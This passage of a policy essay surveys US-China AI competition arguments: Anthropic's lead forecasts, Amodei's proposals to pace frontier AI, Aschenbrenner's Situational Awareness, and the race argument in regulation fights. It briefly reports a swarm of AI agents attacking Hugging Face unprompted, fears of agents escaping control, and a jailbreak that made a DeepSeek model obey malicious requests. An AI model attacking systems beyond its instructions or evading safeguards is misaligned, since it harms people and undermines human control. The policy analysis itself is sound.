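Four months later, in *2028* (2026), Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It said that Washington might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it acted quickly. Anthropic expected such a lead to give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for the most advanced AI, as well as an edge in cyber defence, more leverage over Beijing and a larger share of the world market.

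Chinese companies had stayed close, Anthropic argued, only through smuggled chips, rented foreign computing power and distillation (training on the outputs of American models). The company therefore asked Washington to:

- close the gaps in the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and spend more on enforcement
- punish distillation, perhaps with a law making clear that it is illegal, and help American companies share information about it
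- promote exports of American AI.

Anthropic also answered the objection that scarcity would make Chinese developers more inventive. It argued that finding a more efficient method takes many experiments, which need computing power, so a company with more chips should also discover better methods. That is a reasonable argument for expecting the lead to grow. But the paper gives no calculation for its forecast of 12 to 24 months, and it should have included one because the forecast is so important to its case.

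The alternative scenario for 2028 is a "neck-and-neck" race, in which Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic says this would discourage caution, because companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release products quickly, without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate AI for fear of falling behind.

The company cites Chinese practice as evidence that safety would suffer. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When American government testers used a common technique to bypass safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

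These figures are a good reason to worry about Chinese models, but they don't show that close competition caused the problem. They also don't show that American companies would be more careful if they had a longer lead, and none of Anthropic's three requests would require them to be.

The race that Anthropic feared had also more or less arrived by 2026, when the gap was roughly the few months described in the paper's bad scenario. If the paper is right about the effects of close competition, American developers were already under heavy pressure to cut corners.

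Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and prefers to call it an ongoing contest. The correction is sensible, but it fits badly with a paper that describes a brief opportunity to lock in an advantage and ends by supporting people who want democracies to be "winning in 2028".

### Slowing the frontier

In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that he no longer thought chip controls and the other measures safety advocates had requested were enough. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the American government to prepare to "pace" the automation of AI research through international agreements, according to the Institute for Progress. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned, writing that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In *What the Past Tumultuous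 Week in AI Safety is All About*, Mok (2026) treats the resignation as the start of the week that led to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Amodei published on 12 September.

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and this process could outrun people's ability to control it. The second was an incident that alarmed him, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face although nobody had told them to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

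Amodei still thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He called current models a "gold mine" and thought another year or two of work on them before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps:

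1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside experts the sort of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
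3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

According to *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also backed the idea. Reece, a software developer who preferred OpenAI's products, thought it significant that Amodei and Altman had agreed on anything.

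At the end of November Amodei followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing in general. He noted that the White House and the industry had by then advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators in an accord. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

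In this sequel Amodei still rejected a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Puel calls the September essay a reversal. Amodei did reverse his view on speed, but he still believed that democracies must finish first and still supported denying China chips.

### Does a slowdown fit with chip controls?

As Bauschard explains, Amodei thought the democracies could slow down only by as much time as they were ahead of Chinese projects. If they slowed by more, China could take the lead, and Amodei feared that it would either lose control of its AI or use it to dominate democracies militarily.

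This limit connects the September essay to the May paper. A lead of 12 to 24 months would give Amodei the extra year or two he wanted for safety research, but a lead of three months would be too short.

Suppose America is three months ahead and its developers slow to three-quarters of their normal speed. In a year they make nine months' worth of progress. If China continues at full speed, it makes twelve months' worth and catches up. If chip controls slow China to three-quarters speed as well, the lead stays at three months. If the controls slow China to half speed, the lead doubles to six months even though America has slowed too.

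A slowdown at home and controls on China can fit together, and for somebody who accepts Amodei's limit, the controls make a long slowdown possible. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a hostile article in a Chinese state newspaper, quotes Amodei's prediction that the measures would widen the lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years". But he thought a swarm of agents could threaten the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, so American developers may need to slow down long before chip controls have widened the lead enough to allow it.

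America's computing power could cover some of that gap. Parrack defines pacing as running AI research below full speed, for example by limiting the computing power it can use, while still selling and using AI. By his estimate, a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore match its rival's research with part of its resources and spend the rest on safety and security.

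Parrack also considers how much computing power each country would have left for using AI. Give America nine units and China one. If China put half a unit into research and one American company matched it, America would have 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. (If three American companies each matched it, the ratio would still be 15.)

He adds that a steadier pace might not make America slower overall, since accidents have forced OpenAI to pause training and cancel a release. He acknowledges an obvious weak point in his argument, which is that China might pool its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. Still, he makes a better case than Amodei does that America can begin to slow down before its lead in models grows.

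Anthropic says Chinese companies stay close behind American ones partly by copying their models. If so, slower American progress would give them less to copy, and China might slow down somewhat without any agreement.

The plan is weakest on international cooperation. Amodei wants to widen America's lead while seeking China's help to slow AI worldwide, but Salib doubts that China would accept a deal that left it permanently second. Beijing attacked the September essay. If China refuses to cooperate, the democracies can still slow down for as long as their lead lasts, but the global step of the plan fails.

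### Critics of the case against China

Bauschard argues that the September essay contradicts itself, because Amodei describes AI that may escape human control when he discusses safety but assumes, when he discusses China, that the same AI will obey whichever government owns it. Amodei allows for both possibilities, since he writes that Chinese projects might lose control and would be dangerous even if they didn't. But he gives less weight to the possibility that the United States would also lose control if it won the race, which was Tegmark's objection to the entente strategy.

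Bauschard also asks what it means to lead in AI. America might have the best model for solving mathematical problems while China has more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. A lead in cyberattacks matters only if the attacks defeat the other side's defences and work outside a laboratory, and if the lead lasts beyond the next release. He wants people who warn of a Chinese lead to specify which ability they mean and what China could do with it.

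The May paper drew a stronger version of the charge that the China argument is mostly assertion. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter about Chinese AI, compares Anthropic's position to religious dogma, with unquestioned beliefs, claims to special knowledge and a refusal to consider contrary evidence.

This is too harsh on the parts of the paper about computing power, where Anthropic cites production estimates and complaints from Chinese executives and answers two common objections. The charge fits the political claims much better. Anthropic assumes that democratic governments would use the extra time to write good rules, and that China would become more cooperative as it fell further behind. Neither is obvious, especially when the American government has shown so little interest in regulating AI.

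Other critics doubt Amodei's motives. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026), Shultz accuses him of "agitating for an AI Cold War" while denying that he is doing so. Shultz also notes that Amodei told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China".

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, had boasted of a potential market worth $30 trillion, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He thinks every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise any part that got in its way.

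Karpf is particularly sceptical about embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them, whereas Anthropic's evaluators are there by invitation. He argues that if they earn a fifth of what the company's employees earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if the industry's backers pay them as much as employees, they won't be independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. This is a strong objection to voluntary evaluation but a weaker one to Amodei's full proposal, because he had asked governments to make evaluators compulsory and later included them in his outline for a law.

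Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies. A crackdown on distillation would protect its main product from imitators, and government promotion of American AI abroad would bring it customers. A slowdown that applied to every company would also help whichever one was ahead when it began. Amodei promised that developers could slow down together "without sacrificing commercial advantage". On the other hand, Anthropic has given up business from Chinese-owned companies, and a delay in training its next model could cost it money. A critic still has to show that the arguments are wrong, since a policy can serve both a company and the public. But the company's estimates of how far ahead America could get, and how quickly, deserve more scrutiny than those of a disinterested researcher.

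### The objection that slowing down helps China

Trump wrote his "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" post in response to the September essay. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with him and argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the freely downloadable models that everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan would damage America's chances of both.

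Leavy is more convincing about downloadable models. China already leads in these, and by his account people downloaded one Chinese family, Qwen, three billion times in six months. A company can't recall a model once others have copies of it, so American developers of open models would find it very hard to meet rules that expect them to withdraw dangerous models, while Chinese developers would be free to ignore those rules. But Leavy's argument about superintelligence overlooks that Amodei limited the slowdown so that China wouldn't get there first.

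Hal Brands, a foreign policy scholar at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, takes a more moderate view. In AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), he accepts that America could do both, but only if it makes a serious effort to ensure that China holds back as well. Amodei also wants China to hold back eventually, but he would let the democracies start before China does.

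Amodei returned to the objection in November. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his reply that Washington has other ways to restrain China and that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He endorsed the three chip bills then before Congress: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Mowshowitz, a writer who worries far more than Amodei about losing control of AI, agrees with him about China. But he complains that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence itself, and that this pushes its American competitors to go faster.

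## The Situational Awareness essays and their readers in Washington

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, three years out of university and recently fired by OpenAI, published a 165-page series of essays online. He predicted AGI by about 2027, followed by a US government project to build superintelligence before China could. Five months later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and some safety advocates blamed the essays. The two proposals are similar, but there is little direct evidence that Aschenbrenner's led to the commission's.

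### From effective altruism to OpenAI

Aschenbrenner came from the centre of the AI safety world. According to a 2025 profile in Fortune, he entered Columbia University at 15, co-founded its effective altruism chapter and graduated top of his class at 19. He then worked at the FTX Future Fund, the charity of Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His colleagues there included William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, and Avital Balwit, now Dario Amodei's chief of staff. The charity collapsed with FTX in November 2022. The next year he joined OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI far more intelligent than people.

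OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for leaking internal information. He says he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers, which he considered normal practice. He thinks the real reason was a memo he wrote warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. OpenAI denies this.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner thanks Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and Carl Shulman, a co-author of *Racing to the Precipice*, among others. But he rejects much of what safety advocates wanted. In *Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter, he credits the "doomers" with seeing AGI coming early, then calls their proposals "naive and unworkable". He is ruder about the people who want to accelerate AI and deny its risks. He calls his own position "AGI realism", by which he means that superintelligence is a matter of national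 security, that America must lead, and that "we need to not screw it up".

### From trend lines to a government project

Aschenbrenner measures progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in algorithms. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he estimates that each had been growing about threefold a year. Together they increase effective compute about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4. His best guess was higher, about 100,000-fold by the end of 2027, but that required a training cluster costing $100 billion or more, which he called only "plausible".

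The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken a similar increase. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a bright high-school student, and thought another such step might produce the equivalent of an expert with a doctorate. He also expected large gains from "unhobbling", or removing practical limits on what a model can do, for example by letting it use a computer or work on a problem for weeks. He used "AGI" to mean a system that could do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer.

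He expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI can do AI research. *From AGI to Superintelligence* estimates that the chips available by then could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, compared with a few hundred people at a leading laboratory. He assumes research would go ten times faster, a much smaller increase than in the number of researchers, because they would have to share limited computing power for their experiments. At that rate, a decade of algorithmic progress would take a year, and he expects superintelligence by 2030.

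Aschenbrenner admits that the last 10% of a researcher's job might be hard to automate, though he thinks this would cause a delay of only a couple of years. He takes an objection from his friend James Bradbury more seriously. Bradbury asked why the tens of thousands of academics in the field don't contribute more to progress at the leading laboratories. If the reason is a lack of computing power, adding millions of automated researchers might help much less than Aschenbrenner expects.

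*The Free World Must Prevail* makes the military argument. In the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 people and killed tens of thousands. Superintelligence could produce decades of military progress in a few years, so Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He expects it to overcome even nuclear deterrence, partly because better sensors could find submarines. He thinks even a few months might suffice if progress were fast enough.

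Aschenbrenner differed from Amodei on how China might catch up. He praised the chip controls but did not expect them to keep China out of the race. He thought Chinese factories could make good enough chips, that China could build power stations much faster than America, and that its spies could easily steal the algorithms. His most urgent demand was therefore better security at American laboratories.

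He calls the last step *The Project*. He predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and that some kind of government AGI project would be running by 2028. The laboratories would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, though the state wouldn't necessarily own them. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. His main reasons are that no private company can keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, and that no chief executive should personally command the most powerful weapon in the world.

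### Two years or two months

Aschenbrenner's safety argument for a lead is unusually concrete. He thinks developers might have to stop for six months at the most dangerous point, or devote much of their computing power to learning to control their systems. America could use part of a two-year lead to do this, but a two-month lead would leave it "no margin at all for safety".

Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty with China "fanciful". He says the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of weapons, so neither had much to gain by cheating. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win by cheating. He would offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence.

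This is a better argument against treaties than hawks usually give, but it also leaves Aschenbrenner's own plan open to Katzke and Futerman's objection that China might attack before America could finish. He himself writes in a footnote that there will be "a big incentive to try to disable the enemy superintelligence clusters". The deal he proposes would come after the period when an attack is most likely.

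The plan also depends on safety researchers solving the problem of control in the time a lead would give them. Aschenbrenner calls the problem solvable. *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, praises his candour about the danger but disputes that claim. If the response is right, a lead of two years might be no safer than a lead of two months.

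### The forecasts in late 2026

In *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), Kannegieter listed several "leaps of faith" behind the prediction of AGI by 2027. He wrote that language models invented facts and couldn't reason, that developers were running out of good data, and that nobody knew whether artificial data could replace it. He cited a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%.

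Several of Aschenbrenner's predictions have held up well. About six weeks after Kannegieter's article, OpenAI released a model that reasoned at length before answering, much as Aschenbrenner had predicted. He had also expected models to master GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, within a generation or two. The best score was then about 60%, and Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports 94.3% for a Google model by May 2026. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code and had proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. It could not yet do a researcher's whole job, but Aschenbrenner's deadline for that is a year away and looks far more realistic than it did when Kannegieter criticised it.

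Aschenbrenner's forecasts about the data-centre build-out have a mixed record. He thought electricity would limit data centres more than money would, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, and Dubach notes that this later became the industry's consensus. He also imagined a trillion-dollar cluster using 100 gigawatts, with construction under way by about 2028. Epoch AI's *Frontier data center power* lists the largest AI data centre in June 2026 at 946 megawatts, less than a hundredth of that. It projects about 1.7 gigawatts for the largest at the start of 2028.

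He wrongly expected models that anyone can download to fall a couple of years behind the best private ones. By December 2026, the best Chinese downloadable model was only about three months behind. A tally in the discussion of *How did Leopold do*, also on the forum, lists this forecast as wrong, those on capabilities and spending as right, and AGI by 2027 and The Project as still open. The mistake matters for his argument about safety because, if downloadable models are a fair guide, America's lead is much closer to the two months he feared than to the two years he wanted.

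The political forecasts in Situational Awareness have the least support so far. Private companies still own the leading AI projects. Situational Awareness told Americans to prepare for an all-out Chinese effort, which has not appeared, at least in public. Washington has started to treat some models as security matters, and in June 2026 it restricted foreign access to an Anthropic model, but it is still far from running a laboratory itself.

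Aschenbrenner also expected a frightening demonstration of AI, perhaps autonomous hacking, to push the country towards The Project. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, the best-known response was Amodei's call for a slowdown.

### Who read the essays

Fortune writes that policymakers and national security officials eagerly passed the essays around, but it names none of these readers and quotes no government or congressional staff who had read the essays. Most of its sources were Aschenbrenner's friends, former colleagues and investors, who are much better placed to describe his reputation in San Francisco than the essays' influence in Washington. The best evidence of that influence would be a named official who cited the essays as a reason for a decision.

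Ivanka Trump, who praised the essays on social media, is the most prominent named reader with a connection to government. Her praise shows that the essays had reached the president's family, but she held no government post and did not make AI policy.

There is better evidence that the essays spread the idea of a national AGI project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what such a project would require, says that people had discussed the idea for years before the essays made it mainstream. Like Aschenbrenner, the report emphasizes a secure chain of command, and it compares the controls it proposes to those on nuclear weapons. The press also helped. Less than three weeks after the essays came out, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarized them in ten points for readers who would not finish all 165 pages.

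Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, told Fortune he had thought "some general or national security person" would read the essays and decide to act. His later worry seems closer to what happened. He feared that the essays had reached Washington just as people who wanted to accelerate AI, such as David Sacks, were gaining power, and that these people would use the argument about China whether or not Aschenbrenner shared their aims.

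The Trump administration doesn't seem to have accepted the whole argument. Sriram Krishnan called imminent AGI a distraction, and the president approved sales of H200 chips to China. A government that believed Aschenbrenner would have treated those chips as weapons components. Officials who were influenced by the essays seem to have adopted his conclusion that America must win, but not his reasons for it.

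### The commission's Manhattan Project

The commission's recommendation is the most quoted example of the essays' supposed influence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) lists it first among the proposals to Congress. Under the recommendation, Congress would fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and the government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the Pentagon's purchasing system, so that suppliers had to fill those orders before others.

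The commission's recommendation is quite close to "The Project", in which Aschenbrenner also compared his plan to the Manhattan Project and suggested defence contracts with laboratories and cloud companies. He expected people in Washington to start asking in 2026 or 2027 whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project, but the commission recommended one in November 2024.

However, the recommendation leaves out most of what was distinctive in the essays, including merging laboratories, protecting them from spies, delaying for safety and offering China a deal. Its definition of AGI also differs. The commission wanted systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is nearer to what Aschenbrenner called superintelligence.

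The commission says its chapter draws on a February 2024 hearing, consultations with experts and open-source research. The hearing was four months before the essays came out, but commissioners, staff or the experts they consulted could have read the essays later.

Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, recalled in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that he brought the proposal to his colleagues and told them to assume that China could surprise America at any time. He cited the Apollo programme as well as the Manhattan Project because both relied on contracts with industry. He did not mention Aschenbrenner. Asked about losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. He accepted that there were risks but did not argue, as Aschenbrenner had, that a lead would give America time to deal with them.

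The evidence for a Chinese race to AGI was thin. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner and an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, said that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong 2024, for Reuters). But according to the chapter's key findings, the United States leads in AI models and China's record in AI is mixed. The findings do not mention a Chinese AGI programme.

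The essays may well have made the proposal sound less strange, but Kuiken's account and the text of the recommendation don't establish more than that. The commission's job is to watch China, and it already saw technology as central to the rivalry, so it could have thought of the Manhattan Project without Aschenbrenner.

### A forecast that helps to make itself true

Aschenbrenner writes that his main claim about The Project is "not normative, but descriptive". Many critics in the safety community reply that a race becomes more likely when the people who would run it are told it is coming. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement told Fortune that the story of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy".

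A more developed version of this criticism comes from securitisation theory. In this theory, an issue becomes a security matter when someone with authority persuades an audience that it threatens their existence, and the audience then accepts measures it would normally refuse. For example, a missile that killed five people might start a war, even though nobody bombs a neighbouring country's coal plant because its pollution kills ten people a year.

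In a 2023 doctoral thesis, the political scientist Nathan Sears studied attempts to deal with dangers to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons and the hole in the ozone layer. He found that these attempts tended to fail when the great powers came to see the danger mainly as a threat to their own survival rather than humanity's. After the Second World War, for example, proposals for international control of atomic energy lost out to the arms race.

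Aschenbrenner discusses dangers to all of humanity, but he presents China as the enemy and America as the country that must survive. His critics argue that this makes his safety plan unworkable, because officials who believe national survival depends on superintelligence are unlikely to spend six months of their lead on caution. The United States finished the atomic bomb after Germany's programme had failed, and later raced to close a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

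Kannegieter similarly argues that leaders who believe a few years will decide who dominates the world can justify nearly anything, and he recalls how the domino theory led America into Vietnam. Even a delay of ten years would leave time for safety research and building trust with China. This part of his article has held up much better than his doubts about the technology.

Aschenbrenner answers that governments will notice superintelligence whatever he writes, and that it would be worse if they noticed late. He may be right about the first part. American officials were already treating AI as a security issue when they wrote the 2022 chip controls, so the essays did not start this. But his claim to be merely describing events is weak, because he is advocating a policy when he writes that "if the government project is inevitable, earlier seems better" and calls The Project the only sane option.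 He should have defended this as advocacy, but he dismisses an indefinite pause in a sentence and a treaty in a paragraph and a footnote.

### The author's fund

Around the time he published the essays, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness. Its early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. Shulman became its director of research. By 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion and had returned 47% after fees in six months, according to Fortune. Its disclosed holdings included the chip companies Intel and Broadcom, the power company Vistra, and Core Scientific, a former Bitcoin miner that stood to gain from the AI build-out.

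If Congress spent trillions of dollars on chips and power, as he predicts, companies like these would do extremely well. Kannegieter pointed to the conflict of interest in August 2024, when the fund was still raising money. Many safety researchers felt betrayed because Aschenbrenner had turned arguments for caution into a pitch to investors. One former OpenAI researcher told Fortune that many people agreed with his arguments but disapproved of "stoking the U.S.-China race" or raising money on hype about AGI. The former effective altruist strategist added that a fund of this size supplies meaningful capital to the build-out.

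Aschenbrenner's friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, describes the fund as a "theory of change" and thinks Aschenbrenner gains credibility in finance by betting on what he believes. A spokesperson says nearly all of Aschenbrenner's wealth is in the fund. Other safety researchers agreed with most of his predictions and were glad he had made more people take them seriously.

The bet is good evidence that Aschenbrenner believes his forecasts. He also warned about espionage while still at OpenAI, so he probably did not invent the argument to attract investors. But someone can believe that AGI is near without supporting a national race, and he now profits from the build-out that such a race would accelerate. Readers in Washington can reasonably give his technical predictions more weight than his advice on how the government should respond.

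## How the race argument was used for and against AI regulation

Between 2024 and 2026, opponents of AI regulation cited competition with China to argue against a California safety bill, President Biden's executive order on AI, state laws in general and even a voluntary testing scheme. Over the same period, officials cited foreign threats to justify testing American models and to force two of them off the market for more than two weeks in June 2026. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*, a report on a Washington conference in September 2025, called the race an "all-purpose card" that could support almost any position. Still, people mostly used the fear of falling behind China to argue against rules, and the fear that China or criminals would misuse American models to argue for them.

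### Biden's memorandum

On 24 October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. It warned that America could lose ground to strategic competitors if the government did not adopt AI with "responsible speed". It also told intelligence agencies to help American developers protect their models from foreign spies.

The same memorandum made the AI Safety Institute the main point of contact for developers who wanted the government to test their models. Within 180 days the institute was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. It would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and whether they could carry out malicious acts by themselves or automate the development of other models that could.

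Those last two tests reflect the concerns of safety advocates, and an administration preoccupied with China adopted them. Transformer cites Axios reporters who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China".

This was the closest Washington came to a policy of leading carefully, but the measures for keeping the lead were only loosely connected to those for safety. Companies could decline the tests, and the government gained no power to stop a release. The memorandum also included no request that developers use America's lead to slow down if a test went badly.

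### The campaign against SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which legislators passed in August 2024, would have made developers test their most expensive models for catastrophic dangers before releasing them. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer.

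The firm had not taken this argument from safety advocates. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen had already written, in an essay opposing AI safety regulation, that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance.

OpenAI came closer to borrowing the race argument. In July Sam Altman called on democracies to lead in AI, and in August his company opposed the bill. It argued that AI mattered so much to American competitiveness and national security that the federal government should make the rules for frontier models, though Congress was nowhere near passing any.

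Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected that it singled out models based on their size and cost instead of the risks of their use, so the warnings about China may have had little effect on his decision.

Some critics predicted that SB 1047 would discourage American companies from releasing models that anyone can download, leaving that market to China. Chinese developers took the lead in downloadable models even though the bill never became law. The bill might have weakened the American position further, but American companies' decisions to keep their best models private probably mattered more.

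### The repeal of Biden's order

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. According to Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, Trump considered the order's requirement to share safety tests "radical" and thought it could make America lose its lead over China. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, and David Sacks said the model proved Trump right, arguing that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

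Trump had promised the repeal during the 2024 campaign, arguing that the order hindered innovation, so R1 can't have been the reason for it. Sacks's description of the order is also hard to defend, because its reporting rules didn't limit what companies could build. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the order's two main sets of regulations small compared with what Trump's own officials later put together. China did have testing rules of its own, though they mainly covered forbidden content.

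### The Action Plan and state laws

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Axios' *Trump signs executive orders on AI exports and data centers* (2025) describes the plan as focused on beating China and speeding up AI. The plan called for fewer regulations, faster data centre construction and more government purchases of AI, and it discouraged states from regulating the technology.

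Companies were already presenting their requests this way. By Transformer's count, OpenAI's comments on the plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. OpenAI contrasted "American-led AI built on democratic principles" with the Chinese Communist Party's authoritarian AI. The wording is nearly the same as in Altman's 2024 article and Dario Amodei's entente strategy, and it is the clearest borrowing in any of these episodes. The argument that American developers will suffer if only their Chinese rivals can train on copyrighted work is reasonable but unrelated to making AI safe.

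Alongside deregulation, the plan included three measures that safety advocates had wanted: government evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, support for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

In the fight over state laws, opponents of regulation made more use of the race argument. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in a budget bill, and Ted Cruz championed the idea in the Senate. At the September conference he said beating China had to come before efforts to regulate AI safety, because the winner's values would "dominate AI". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive argued a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead".

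The argument failed in Congress in July 2025, when senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the budget bill. Cruz joined the majority. Many Republicans who wanted to beat China also wanted their states to be able to protect children and musicians from AI. Amodei had publicly opposed the ban too, though he agrees with Cruz that democracies must stay ahead.

Trump then tried to bypass Congress by signing an executive order on overriding state AI laws in December 2025. The order described America as being in a race with its adversaries. The law firm Lathrop GPM treats it as a foundation for the AI security order he signed six months later. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so the administration still needed the courts or Congress to override them.

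### Political committees

Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched the political committee Leading the Future in August 2025. According to Transformer, it raised over $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two committees of its own, one for California and one for candidates in other states.

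In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules and strict controls on chip exports. Voters could therefore hear both opponents and supporters of AI regulation argue that America had to stay ahead of China, with opponents presenting regulation as the obstacle and supporters presenting chip sales as the danger.

### The order Trump cancelled in May 2026

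The closest test of the argument began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Jerome Powell called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about it. Officials then drafted an executive order.

Most of the draft was about strengthening the government's computer systems. It also proposed a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release, so that officials and selected companies could find and fix vulnerabilities. One clause stated that nothing in its section authorised compulsory licensing. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the order about as modest a measure as the government could have written.

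Trump was to sign the AI executive order on 21 May with technology executives present. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already on planes to Washington. Trump told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports that he thought the order "could have been a blocker".

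Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Frazier and Rozenshtein report the concerns that Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, is said to have raised:

1. A voluntary review could harden into a licensing system.
2. Licensing would slow American developers.
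3. Slower development would hand China the lead.

Sources gave other explanations. One told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Some told Nextgov that several chief executives couldn't attend. People in the industry also wondered why the Treasury would lead the work on software flaws when other agencies had more expertise.

China was therefore the president's public reason and part of the private case against the order, but his dislike of regulation might have been enough on its own. The industry was also divided. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured the vetting system. Some of Trump's supporters favoured it too, and days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had asked him to go further and make testing compulsory.

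### The order he signed in June

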